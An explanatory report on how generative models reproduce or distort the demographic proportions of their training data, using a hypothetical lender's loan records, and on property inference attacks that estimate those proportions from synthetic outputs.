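# Privacy and fairness risks when generative models reproduce the demographic proportions of their training data

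## Group proportions, generative models and synthetic data

A generative model produces new text, images or table rows that resemble its training data. When those data describe people, the model tends to reproduce each group in roughly the same proportion. If three in ten patients in a hospital's records have diabetes, about three in ten of the model's synthetic patients will have it too. The hospital wants this, because a researcher using the synthetic records would otherwise get the prevalence of diabetes wrong. But anyone who counts the synthetic patients also learns the prevalence among the real ones, which the hospital may have wanted to keep private. Anything the researcher builds from the synthetic records also starts from the same mix of people, including any groups with few records at the hospital.

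### What a generative model does

*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) describes a generative model as learning the probability distribution behind a dataset. This description treats each record as a draw from the distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible record. The model learns the distribution during training, when an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that govern its output, until they represent that distribution. Anyone with access to the trained model can then sample from it as often as they like, and each sample is a new record.

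Drawing rows at random from the training table would match the training data perfectly, but it would release real records. It also couldn't produce anything new because, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the observed frequencies give probability zero to anything absent from the data. A useful model has to assign some probability to plausible records that nobody has seen, and the main families of models do this in different ways.

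A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, and the discriminator classifies samples as real or generated. Training pushes the generator to produce samples that the discriminator misclassifies.

Diffusion models are trained using a process that adds noise to real data step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps (Lai, Song and colleagues, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). To generate an image, the model starts from fresh noise and removes it a little at a time.

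A language model is a distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. It gives each next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training a language model means searching for parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. The model then generates text by drawing one token, appending it and drawing the next. Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means a passage is typical of the language, not that it is correct.

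Tabular synthesizers produce tables with a row for each person and a column for each attribute. *Synthetic Tabular Data*, a survey by Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), distinguishes statistical methods from those that use neural networks. The statistical methods measure how often particular values occur together, then sample from a model of those frequencies. Among the neural methods, CTGAN adapts the GAN to tables, TabDDPM adapts the diffusion model, and GReaT writes each row as text and further trains an existing language model on that text. Another approach, implemented in the software package *tidysynthesis* (Williams, Seeman and Morrison, 2026), fills in one column after another, drawing each value from a model that takes account of the columns already filled. For loan applications, it might draw the applicant's sex first, then an income given the sex, then the lender's decision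 given both.

### Why organisations share a copy or a model

Synthetic data are records, images or text drawn from a generative model and used in place of real data. People usually create them because a dataset would be useful to others who aren't allowed to see it. Cormode and colleagues give the examples of a shop's purchase records and a hospital's patient records, and cite European and Californian privacy laws that limit what the shop or hospital can share. Deleting names from the real data offers only weak protection. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a practical guide written mostly at Google, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that attackers have re-identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets by linking them with outside information.

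Public bodies as well as companies have taken up synthetic data. The US Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service are adopting synthetic data products, according to Williams and colleagues. In April 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, published *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, a report on a dataset intended to help firms test new ways of detecting money laundering. Legal and privacy constraints often prevent the sharing of such financial data, so the FCA and its partners, including the Alan Turing Institute, used real British retail banking data to generate a fully synthetic dataset and added invented laundering schemes to it.

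Ganev and De Cristofaro write that, between about 2018 and 2022, the data holder used the model to make one synthetic dataset to share and then discarded the model. Newer products let customers query the model itself, generate as many datasets as they want, and ask for particular kinds of record, for instance to rebalance a lopsided table. *Exploring Privacy and Fairness Risks in Sharing Diffusion Models* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies an arrangement of this kind. One organisation trains a diffusion model on private data and gives another black-box access, meaning that the second can obtain the model's outputs but cannot see its parameters. The second organisation samples a dataset and trains a predictive model, called a downstream classifier, only on that synthetic data. Someone who wants to count groups can keep drawing records from a model for as long as the access lasts, whereas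 a released table has a fixed number of rows.

Ponomareva and colleagues call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is private merely because its records are artificial, since generative models can memorise and repeat details of their training data. Repeating records is a defect, and a better model would do it less. Leaking group proportions is harder to object to, because a model that reproduces them is working as intended. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, observe that attacks which recover statistical properties of the training data are difficult to distinguish from the purpose of statistical machine learning, which is to capture such properties.

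### A lender's 10,000 records

A group proportion is the share of a dataset's records that belong to a given group. Write g(x) = 1 if record x belongs to the group and g(x) = 0 if it does not. For a dataset of n records, the group proportion is then

r = (1/n) × [g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)],

or 1/n times the number of records in the group. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026) use this definition in *QuanText*, a method for releasing text while hiding such a number, and they allow the group to be a combination of attributes, such as men with diabetes. The records need not be rows of a table. In a collection of conversations between doctors and patients, each conversation is a record, and somebody or some program has to read it to decide whether g is 1 or 0.

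A hypothetical lender has 10,000 past loan applications, 7,000 from men and 3,000 from women. It approved 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

| | Approved | Refused | All | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 3,500 | 3,500 | 7,000 | 50% |
| Women | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 | 30% |
| All applicants | 4,400 | 5,600 | 10,000 | 44% |

The group proportion of men is r = 7,000/10,000 = 0.7, and that of women is 0.3. The lender trains a tabular synthesizer on the 10,000 records and gives a software company a synthetic table of 1,000 rows. If the synthesizer is faithful, the table will contain about 700 men, about 350 of them approved, and about 300 women, about 90 of them approved. The table will then preserve the proportions, but the company cannot tell from it how many applications the lender holds, because a synthetic table can have any number of rows.

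The first risk is that a rival, or the public, can learn the 70/30 split, which the lender may regard as confidential because it shows whom the business reaches. Suri and Evans use nearly the same case, in which an outsider works out from a loan-scoring model what proportion of the training data has a particular race or other protected attribute. The second risk is to future applicants. If the software company trains a downstream classifier on the synthetic table to recommend approvals, the classifier learns from a population that is 70% male and in which men fare better, and it can reproduce both features in its decisions. This requires no attacker, although Luo and colleagues also consider a data holder who skews the training data on purpose. The FCA's Synthetic Data Expert Group (2025) published *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services*, which does not represent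 the regulator's own views. The report advises firms to evaluate whether their way of generating data could perpetuate or amplify bias.

A common measure of the second risk is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the rates at which a classifier gives two groups the favourable prediction. A classifier that recommended approval for 50% of men and 30% of women would have a gap of 20 percentage points, the same as the gap in the lender's past decisions. The measure does not account for differences in applicants' incomes or debts, so a gap of 20 points is a reason to look further but does not by itself prove that the lender treated anyone unfairly.

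### Learning about a dataset and learning about a person

Estimating a group proportion of the training data from a model or its output is property inference, or distribution inference in part of the literature. The two better-known privacy attacks have an individual as their target. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), sets out all three in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and on the lender's data they come to quite different questions:

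- *Property inference:* what share of the 10,000 applications came from men?
- *Membership inference:* is this particular woman's application among the 10,000?
- *Attribute inference:* given her age, postcode and income, did the lender refuse her?

Disclosing that someone is in a dataset can harm them even if no other detail is disclosed. NIST gives the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone took part reveals their diagnosis. By contrast, the answer to the property question, for example that 70% of the applicants were men, does not show whether any particular man applied.

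The terms are easy to confuse because some older papers use "attribute inference" for what this report calls property inference, as Suri and Evans complain. They also distinguish the records a model was trained on from the wider distribution those records came from. For the lender, this would be the difference between the 10,000 applications on file and the stream of people who apply. The difference hardly matters with so many records. If the file is a random sample from a stream that is 70% male, the standard deviation of the male share in the file is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or slightly under half a percentage point.

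Information about a group can also be information about a person when the dataset is very small or covers only one person. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) gives the example of federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model while each keeps its own data. If one device is a phone that holds its owner's health measurements, a property of that dataset is also a fact about the owner.

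Differential privacy, the standard formal protection for personal data, addresses the questions about individuals. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a set parameter. With ε = 0.1, no output becomes more than about 1.11 times as likely, and with ε = 1 the limit is about 2.72 times. Many systems use a slightly looser version that also allows a very small probability of failure. To meet the guarantee, developers usually add random noise while they train the generative model, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that people can then sample from the model any number of times without weakening the guarantee. For the woman who applied to the lender, a small epsilon means that the synthetic table would have looked much the same without her record. The guarantee does not cover the 70/30 split,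 which is a fact about all 10,000 records.

### Group shares and the rates within groups

A faithful copy of the lender's table preserves two features that are easy to run together. One is the group shares, 70% men and 30% women. The other is the outcome rate within each group, 50% approval for men and 30% for women. Suri and Evans write the general form of the split as

p(x) = p(men) × p(x | men) + p(women) × p(x | women),

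where p(x) is the probability of drawing a record x, p(men) is the share of men, and p(x | men) is the probability of that record among men alone. (Their formula has a group and its complement, without naming the sexes.) The overall approval rate follows from it: 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 35% + 9% = 44%.

Someone who edits the copy can change the group shares without changing the approval rates, or the reverse. Suppose the lender releases a table with equal numbers of men and women but keeps each group's approval rate. The overall rate falls to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 30% = 40%, and counting the rows no longer reveals the true split, but the gap between men and women is still 20 points. Now suppose the lender instead keeps the 70/30 split and relabels decisions until both groups have a rate of 44%. The overall rate stays at 44% and the gap disappears, but readers can still count the split. Hiding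 the split, which a rival might want to know, therefore requires changing the shares, while removing the approval gap requires changing the rates. The shares still matter to fairness because a classifier trained on the original mix has fewer than half as many women as men to learn from.

Changing or removing one column does not always hide the group shares, either. Suppose the lender deletes the applicants' sex from the table but leaves in the decisions, which show an overall approval rate of 44%. An outsider who knows from another source that the lender approves 50% of men and 30% of women can calculate that the share of men is (44 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.7.

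## When a model copies the proportions of its data and when it distorts them

The lender's synthetic table comes out about 70% male only if the synthesizer reproduces the proportions of its training data. Most synthesizers roughly do, because their training penalises any other share. How far a model departs from those proportions depends on its design, the settings its user chooses when generating records and, if it takes written instructions, the wording of those instructions.

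### Why training favours the true share

Suppose a model has a single number to learn: q, the probability that the next application comes from a man. Maximum likelihood training, which makes the training data as probable as possible, amounts to minimising a loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training records. The lender's model gives probability q to each of the 7,000 men's records and 1 − q to each of the 3,000 women's, so the loss is

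L(q) = −[0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q)].

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q). It equals zero when 0.7 × (1 − q) = 0.3 × q, which is true only at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.611. It rises to 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9, and it becomes infinite at q = 1, where the model assigns zero probability to women's applications. If the goal were instead to guess each applicant's sex as accurately as possible, the best strategy would be to guess "man" every time, and the output would be 100% male.

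Real records contain more than a sex, but the result carries over. The probability of a record is the probability of its group times the probability of the remaining details given the group, so

log p(x) = log p(group) + log p(x | group).

The total loss is therefore L(q) plus a term for how well the model reproduces the records within each group. If training can adjust the two terms separately, as in a synthesizer that draws the applicant's sex first, q still settles at 0.7.

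In a large neural network the same parameters affect both terms, and L(q) is very flat near its minimum. At q = 0.75 the loss is 0.617, only 0.006 more than at the true share. A change to the parameters that makes the synthetic incomes slightly more realistic can therefore easily lower the total loss, even if it moves the share of men by five points. So the derivation gives a reason to expect a roughly correct share, but not an exact one. It is also of little use for GANs, which do not use likelihood, and for diffusion models, which usually minimise a noise-prediction error that is only indirectly connected with likelihood. For those models the evidence has to come from experiments.

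### How closely diffusion models match their data

Distribution coverage is how fully a generative model's samples reflect the variety and shares in its training data. In 2024, Luo and colleagues proposed checking it by comparing a group's share of the training data with its share of the output and accepting a small difference, such as 0.05. They trained several kinds of diffusion model, mostly on 6,000 small images of handwritten digits or faces, and found that the difference tended to stay below 0.05. Training sets of 4,000 to 10,000 images gave consistent results.

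Their experiment on tabular data is easier to interpret, because nobody has to guess a record's group from a picture. They made versions of Adult, a standard dataset of census records, in which the share of white people among the high earners was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They then trained a TabDDPM model on each version and counted 200 synthetic rows. The average errors were 0.064, 0.039, 0.040, 0.011 and 0.043.

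Some of this error comes from counting only 200 rows. Even if a model copied a 50% share perfectly, the count would typically be off by about 0.03. But chance does not explain the error of 0.064 at a true share of 0.1, and that error is nearly two-thirds of the share. A margin of 0.05 is tolerable for the lender's 30% of women, but a group that makes up 5% of the records could double or disappear within it.

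### Shares that go wrong in training

A GAN can leave out a group almost entirely, because each sample can pass as real to the discriminator even if nearly all of them come from the same group. The discriminator can in principle learn to reject kinds of sample that are too common, but the generator often still produces only a few kinds and drops the rest, a failure known as mode collapse. When half the digits in the training data were zeros, one of the GANs that Luo and colleagues tested produced 80% zeros. Another GAN trained on the same digits had an error of less than 0.1, so GANs don't always collapse this way. On photographs of celebrities, half of them men, the two GANs missed the true share by 0.09 to 0.17 and the diffusion models by less than 0.06. Mislabelling may explain part of that difference, since a classifier identified the men and the GAN faces were of lower quality.

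Limited capacity causes a different distortion, in which the model keeps each column's proportions but loses the links between columns. Suppose the lender's synthesizer is too simple to represent any such link, so it draws sex and decision independently. Likelihood training still sets the share of men at 70% and the overall approval rate at 44%, because those values fit each column best. But 44% of the synthetic women are approved, instead of 30%, and 44% of the men, instead of 50%. Anyone who counted the rows would find the right split between men and women but no approval gap.

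Stopping training early seems to have only a small effect on the proportions a model produces. Luo and colleagues normally trained their image models for 1,500 passes through the data, but they also stopped at 600, 800, 1,000, 1,200 and 1,400 passes and counted 1,000 images each time. From 800 passes on, the error never exceeded 0.05. At 600 it reached 0.078 for one type of model, and they attribute the larger errors to images whose features were hard to make out. But the training data in this test were half male and half female, so the test could not have detected a model that exaggerates majorities.

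Bias amplification occurs when a majority's share is larger in a model's output than in its training data. The depth of a diffusion model's network appears to affect it. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that is 58.3% female, and generated 10,000 images. The models differed in their number of encoding blocks, the stages that condense an image into a more abstract representation before the network rebuilds it.

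| Encoding blocks | Women in the output |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.7% |
| 2, with more parameters | 59.2% |
| 3 | 60.8% |
| 4 | 62.8% |
| 5 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 71.2% |

The deepest model overshot the data's proportions by almost 13 percentage points. With 10,000 images, chance would account for about one point at most. The enlarged two-block model served as a control. It had roughly as many parameters as the six-block model in the matching experiment on digits, yet stayed close to the data's proportions, which suggests that depth caused the overshoot rather than size. The digit experiments, which mixed sixes and nines in ratios from 60:40 to 90:10, showed the same pattern.

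Hakemi and colleagues explain the effect by comparing a diffusion model to a method that bases each answer on the most similar training examples. They argue that a deeper network merges more examples into one, and that the result tends to resemble the majority group. In the lender's case, if each synthetic applicant took the majority sex among three randomly chosen training records, the share of men would rise from 70% to 78%. With five records it would be 84%. A 50/50 dataset would stay at 50/50 however many records were used. The explanation relies heavily on the analogy, but the measured drift is large enough to take seriously without it. An ordinary check for variety would not have detected the drift, because the deeper models' images differed more from one another even as the minority's share fell.

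### Settings that change the share after training

Changing a trained model's settings can change the demographic shares in its output. In a diffusion model, a procedure called the sampler determines how many steps the model takes to remove noise and whether it adds fresh noise along the way. Users usually choose these settings for speed and image quality.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, held the trained models fixed and varied the sampler. In one of their datasets, which shows digits on coloured backgrounds, 90% of the images have the colour assigned to their digit. Fewer than 90% of the generated images had the matching colour when the sampler took few steps, and more than 90% did when it took many. The same model could therefore reduce or amplify the bias in its data, depending on the number of sampling steps, which the user can change.

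They found a similar trend in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator, when they prompted it for a portrait photo of a lawyer. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, which cut the share of women by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The image quality score levelled off early while the share of men kept rising, so a user who asked for extra steps would have got a higher proportion of men with little visible improvement in the images.

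Adding fresh noise also increased the bias, but only in the middle of the process. Roos and colleagues suggest that the group is decided during that period, and that a random jump is more likely to put an image on a path towards the majority than away from it. They also suggest that with few steps, numerical errors push some images off the usual paths and towards rarer results. Neither idea is settled. On the coloured digits, the number of steps mattered only when the sampler added fresh noise, whereas the images of lawyers changed with the number of steps even without it.

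Guidance is a setting that makes an image follow its prompt more closely. At each step the network estimates which direction would make the image more probable, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then combines the two estimates:

guided direction = (1 + w) × (direction with prompt) − w × (direction without prompt).

When the guidance weight w is 0, there is no guidance. A larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes images that fit the prompt from images in general. In experiments by Roos and colleagues, raising w increased the majority group's share of the generated images from below its share of the training data to above it.

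An idealised calculation shows why. If guidance acted on the group alone, it would make each group's share proportional to p(group | prompt)^(1+w) / p(group)^w. Suppose the lender's model accepts the prompt "approved". Men make up 3,500 of the 4,400 approved applicants, or 79.5%, and 70% of all applicants. At w = 1, men get a weight of 0.795² / 0.7 ≈ 0.904 and women 0.205² / 0.3 ≈ 0.139, so the share of men among the synthetic approvals rises to about 87%. For the prompt "refused", the same formula lowers the share of men from 62.5% to about 54%, because men are less common among refusals than among all applicants and guidance exaggerates that difference. Guidance therefore raises the share of whichever group the prompt makes more likely than usual, even if that group is the smaller one.

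Language models have a comparable setting, temperature. Before drawing a token, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. T = 1 leaves the probabilities alone. If the lender's model writes "man" or "woman" in one step, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, then T = 0.5 squares them, and the share of men becomes

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

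As T approaches 0 the share approaches 100%, and at T = 2 it falls to about 60%. Low temperatures are popular because they cut down on odd or incoherent text, so a user can cause this distortion without thinking about groups at all. (A data holder can also cause it on purpose, to hide the true share.)

The result depends on the model choosing the group in a single step. Suppose instead that only the first name indicates an applicant's sex, and that the model can generate seven men's names and three women's names, each with probability 0.1. Temperature has no effect on equal probabilities, so the share of men stays at 70%. But a low temperature favours the most probable token, even if it belongs to the smaller group. If all the women have the same name, with probability 0.3, then at T = 0.5 the men's names have a combined weight of 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and the women's name has a weight of 0.09,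 so the output is 56% female.

### Prompts, and what to compare the output with

When a model takes prompts, it is not obvious which proportions in the training data its output should match. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied how Stable Diffusion depicts occupations. For each occupation, they compared the balance of men and women in generated images with the balance in training images whose captions named that occupation. By this measure, the model amplified the bias in its training data by 12.57% on average.

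But captions tend to be detailed and may mention a person's gender, whereas researchers deliberately leave such details out of their prompts. Suppose 1,000 captions contain "president", with 800 men and 200 women in the pictures, and half of the women's captions include the word "woman" while none of the men's mention gender. A bare prompt for a president resembles the 900 captions that don't mention gender, and 89% of those go with pictures of men. A model that copied them perfectly would seem to have amplified an 80% majority by nine points. According to Roos and colleagues' summary, much of the amplification disappeared when Seshadri and colleagues compared prompts with similar captions, but some remained. Because captions and prompts differ in this way, Roos and colleagues report only how their lawyers changed, not whether the model amplified the imbalance in its data.

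A comparison across thousands of words requires a count of who appears in the training images, and for years nobody had made one. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides one for a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Software found 276 million people, and a classifier labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of the 200 million who were large enough in the image to judge. It labelled 42% of them as men and 35% as women, and the rest were mixed or unclear. The classifier agreed closely with human checkers on gender but only moderately on ethnicity, where it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another.

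The researchers then audited Stable Diffusion. For each of more than 2,000 words for social roles, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among training images with that word in the caption. They calculated the same share for images generated by two early versions of the model, aiming for 100 usable images per word from each. A straight-line fit between the two shares accounted for 64% of the variation between words in one version and 63% in the other. They obtained similar results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and estimated that such a fit accounts for 60–70% of gender bias overall. Their results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white.

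This is strong evidence that the data shape the output, but it doesn't show that their proportions match, because a straight line can fit perfectly even when they differ. If a model turned every 60% majority into 70% and every 70% majority into 90%, the training data would account for all of the variation even though the model amplified every majority. The comparison is also inexact, since these versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues expected to have a similar mix. They suggest that the unexplained variation could come from indirect associations between words, non-linear effects or amplification by the model. Allowing for curved relationships explained only one to three percentage points more of the variation.

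For most newer image generators, no comparable count of the training data is public, so auditors compare the output with the world's population. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (February 2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues tested eight models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They generated 1,000 faces per model with a neutral request for a portrait of a person and another 1,000 for each of six emotions, for a total of 56,000 faces. A classifier estimated the gender, race and age of each face.

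With the neutral prompt, the share of women ranged from 3.0% for the model Proteus to 95.1% for SANA. Only two models, Kolors and Wan2.1, came close to half. Six of the eight models put more than 80% of their faces in the 20–39 age group. Young Black women made up 1.3% of faces on average, compared with the 5.3% expected from world population figures. The separate totals for age, gender and race don't show all of that shortfall. Of the faces Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced, 97.4% were young, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If those traits were independent, 2.3% of its faces would have been young Black women, but only 0.6% were.

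Small changes to the prompt produced large shifts in age and gender proportions. Asking for an angry person cut the average share of faces aged 20–39 from 80.3% to 40.4%. Kolors produced 46.2% women when prompted in English and 0.3% when prompted in Chinese, although both prompts were gender-neutral. At least one of these results must differ from the share of women in Kolors' training data.

The audit can't show whether any of the eight models copied or distorted its data. A model that produces 95% women may have learned from pictures that were 95% female, it may have distorted a balanced collection, or its developer may have adjusted it after the initial training. The choice of population also matters, since the excess of white faces in some Western models shrank when Wei and colleagues compared them with the United States and Europe instead of the world. They say their study does not establish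 how training decisions led to the outputs. The range from 3% to 95% makes it hard to believe that all eight models simply reflect the pictures generally found on the web, but this is only an inference, because nobody outside the companies has counted the training data.

### When the output can stand in for the data

It is reasonable to assume that output mirrors the training data when a tabular synthesizer or a fairly shallow diffusion model generates records without a prompt, at a temperature of 1 or with no guidance. The group must also not be small, and an error of about five percentage points must be acceptable. The lender's synthetic table can meet all of these conditions. A text-to-image model answering a short prompt usually doesn't, and its output is poor evidence of the exact shares in its training data. Noise added for differential privacy can distort the shares further, and any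 model later trained on the output starts from the distorted shares.

The lender can check the assumption by counting the rows in both tables. In 1,000 faithful synthetic rows, the number of men would usually fall between about 670 and 730. If the table had 840 men, the likely cause would be a fault in the model or a setting such as low temperature. The lender should also count combinations of sex and approval, because the independent synthesizer described above would pass a check on sex alone. A faithful table would have about 90 approved women, give or take 18, but that synthesizer would produce about 132.

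An outsider who sees only the output can't tell whether the model has distorted the proportions of its data. A table that is 84% male could be a faithful copy of data that are 84% male, or it could come from a 70% share and a temperature of 0.5. If the outsider knows the temperature and knows that the model chose the sex in one step, they can work out the lender's true split. The ratio of men to women in the output is 0.49 to 0.09, and its square root is 7 to 3, so the true split is 70/30.

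## Estimating proportions from generated images and tables

An outsider who counts the men in the lender's synthetic table is carrying out property inference in its simplest form. Suri and Evans define property inference more generally, as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both know a distribution D, such as loan applications in general, and two ways of altering it, G₀ and G₁. Here G₀ might change the mix of applicants to 50% men, and G₁ to 70% men. The game has four steps:

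1. The trainer secretly picks b = 0 or b = 1 at random.
2. The trainer draws a dataset from G_b(D) and trains a model on it.
3. The adversary gets access to the model.
4. The adversary guesses b.

The adversary's advantage measures how much better this guess is than chance:

advantage = |P(guess 1 when b = 1) − P(guess 1 when b = 0)|.

The adversary's advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an adversary who is always right. Suppose the lender's model copies proportions exactly and the adversary can draw only ten rows. The best rule is to guess 70% if at least seven of the ten rows describe men. The adversary would then guess 70% about 65% of the time when that is the right answer and 17% of the time when it isn't, for an advantage of 0.48. With 100 rows, the advantage would be about 0.96.

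The adversary only needs two possible distributions worth telling apart, and doesn't need to know the true one. Suri and Evans give the example of a spam filter trained on a company's emails. Shortly before the company publishes its results, an adversary who can tell whether 80% or 50% of the emails were negative in tone may learn that business is going badly.

Someone who has no candidates in mind would rather estimate the group proportion r directly. Suri and Evans acknowledge that their definition does not directly cover this, but they provide a way to measure how much such an estimate reveals. They ask how many real records an adversary would have to see to do equally well:

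equivalent number of records = r(1 − r) / (squared error).

If an outsider's estimate of the lender's 70% proportion is typically off by three percentage points, it is about as accurate as an estimate from a random sample of 233 real applications (0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03² ≈ 233).

### Three sources of error

An outsider can estimate a group's proportion by drawing m samples from a generative model and labeling each one with a property classifier, a model that decides whether a sample belongs to the group. The estimate, r̂, is the fraction of samples classified as belonging to the group. For a table, the outsider usually doesn't need a classifier and can count the entries in a column.

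The estimate can be wrong for three reasons. Write r* for the group's share of the model's output in the long run, and c for the share that the classifier would label as the group in the long run. Then

r̂ − r = (r̂ − c) + (c − r*) + (r* − r).

The terms on the right are the sampling error, the classifier error and the gap between the model and its training data.

**Sampling error** shrinks as the outsider draws more samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of m independent yes-or-no labels is likely to stray from its long-run value: the chance that r̂ misses c by e or more is at most 2exp(−2me²). The classifier's error rate, e_d, limits the distance between c and r*, because each mislabelled sample changes the count by only one. Luo and colleagues combine the two limits:

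P(|r̂ − r*| ≥ e + e_d) ≤ 2exp(−2me²).

In their example, the classifier is 90% accurate, so e_d = 0.1, and the outsider draws 150 images. With e = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2exp(−3), just under 0.1, so the estimate has less than a 10% chance of missing the output's true share by 20 percentage points or more. Luo and colleagues derive the bound for an unbiased classifier, but this argument also works for a biased one if e_d is its error rate on the generated images, not just on real ones.

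The bound is conservative. If half the output belonged to the group and the classifier were perfect, an estimate from 150 images would be off by ten points or more only about 2% of the time. For the lender's table, where e_d = 0, the bound guarantees an error below five points with 95% confidence once the outsider has 738 rows. The lender's released table has only 1,000 rows, and an error below one point would require about 18,400, because dividing the tolerated error by five multiplies the number of rows by 25.

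**Classifier error** doesn't shrink with more samples. Suppose the lender's model generated photographs of applicants instead of table rows, and that the outsider's classifier correctly labelled 90% of the men and 95% of the women. If 70% of the photographs showed men, the classifier would label

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645,

or 64.5%, as men. An outsider who knows the classifier's error rates can undo this. If the classifier labels a fraction a of the men as men and mislabels a fraction b of the women as men, then c = a × r* + b × (1 − r*), so

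r* = (c − b) / (a − b).

In this case (0.645 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back 0.70. The division also magnifies the sampling error, by about 18% here but fivefold with a classifier that labelled only 60% of each sex correctly. The correction also depends on accurate error rates, and classifiers may do worse on generated faces than on the real ones used to test them. If the outsider believed that the classifier recognised 95% of the men when it recognised 90%, the corrected estimate would be 66% rather than 70%.

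The error that a classifier introduces into the estimate depends on the true share. Luo and colleagues describe a classifier that mislabelled 20% of people aged 18–20 and 10% of people aged 30–39. If the younger group made up 10% of the images, the estimate would be 17%, and if it made up 90%, the estimate would be 73%. At a true share of one third, the two groups' errors would cancel. Luo and colleagues advise the attacker to make sure the classifier is unbiased, but applying the correction to this one would recover the true shares of 10% and 90%.

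**The gap between the model and its training data** is the hardest error for an outsider to deal with, because it does not show in the output and the Hoeffding bound does not cover it. If the lender's model had drifted to 75% men, a million photographs and a perfect classifier would give an estimate of 75%. The imperfect classifier would label 68.75% of the photographs as men, which is by chance closer to the true share in the training data, 70%. Correcting for the classifier's mistakes would then improve the estimate of the output but worsen the estimate of the training data.

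### Early results on GANs

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, ran the first property inference attacks on generative models. They used four kinds of GAN across five tasks: estimating the share of men in two collections of face photographs, the share of young people in one of them, the share of zeros among handwritten zeros and ones, and the share of high earners in census records. For each task they trained 40 GANs, eight at each of five true shares from 30% to 70%, and labelled 20,000 samples from each.

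Zhou and colleagues also considered an outsider who can choose the random numbers that a GAN's generator turns into samples. This outsider first trains shadow models on data with known group proportions. For each task, they trained 100 shadow GANs, 20 at each of the five shares. They then searched for 100 sets of input numbers that brought the labelled share of each shadow GAN's output as close as possible to the share in its training data. Finally, they fed the same inputs to the target GAN and averaged the labels of its output. In principle, this can compensate for both the classifier's mistakes and the GAN's own distortions, as long as the shadow models make the same errors as the target.

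| Task | Accuracy of property classifier | Average error, 20,000 random samples | Average error, 100 chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in CelebA (celebrity photographs) | over 95% | 2.4 points | 9.8 points |
| People aged 18–20 in AFAD (photographs of Asian faces) | about 80% | 9.7 points | 10.1 points |
| High earners in census records | over 86% | 2.9 points | 4.5 points |

The result for men in CelebA shows that the method can work well. By Suri and Evans's measure, an average error of 2.4 points is equivalent to seeing up to roughly 400 real records. Suri and Evans tried to estimate the share of women in the CelebA data used to train a smile detector. Their estimates were equivalent to seeing only about 11 records, although they could inspect all of the classifier's parameters. (Another classifier, trained to judge age from X-rays of hands, revealed the equivalent of 269 records.)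 The proportion of women in the training data is of little use for detecting smiles, but any set of generated faces must contain some proportion of women.

The result for age is much weaker than it looks. The average error was 9.7 points, only a little better than the 12 points an outsider would get by ignoring the images and always answering 50%, because the true shares were 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this error to the property classifier, which had to tell people aged 18–20 from people aged 30–39 and was right about 80% of the time. But mislabelling 20% of each age group would have produced an average error of only 4.8 points across the five shares. The rest could come from a classifier that favoured one age group, lower accuracy on generated faces, or GANs that had the proportions wrong.

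A poorly matched classifier can make the estimate badly wrong. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues took an existing gender classifier, trained on a different collection of faces, and applied it to images from GANs trained on AFAD. When 30% of the training photographs showed men, the average estimate was 59%. The same classifier labelled 56% of the real training photographs as men, so nearly all of the error came from the classifier rather than the GANs. A second ready-made gender classifier gave good estimates on both face collections, so an outsider can estimate proportions without data from the target's own source if the classifier is accurate on the target's kind of image.

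Drawing more samples reduced the error only up to a point. For GANs trained on equal numbers of men and women from AFAD, the average error fell from 17.8 percentage points with four images to 3.7 with 1,024. Chance alone explains the error with four images, since four perfectly labelled images would miss 50% by about 19 points on average. With 1,024 images, chance would account for only a little over one point, so most of the remaining error must have come from the classifier and the GANs.

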